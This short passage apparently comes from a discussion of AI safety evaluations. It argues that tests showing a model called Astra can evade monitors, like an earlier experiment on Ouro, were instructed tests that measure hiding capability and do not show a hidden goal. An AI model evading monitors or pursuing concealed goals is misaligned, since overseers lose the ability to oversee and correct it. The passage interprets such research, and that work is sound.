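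Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors also comes from tests that instructed it to. Like the experiment on Ouro, these tests measure how well a model can hide something, and they don't show that Astra has a hidden goal of its own.
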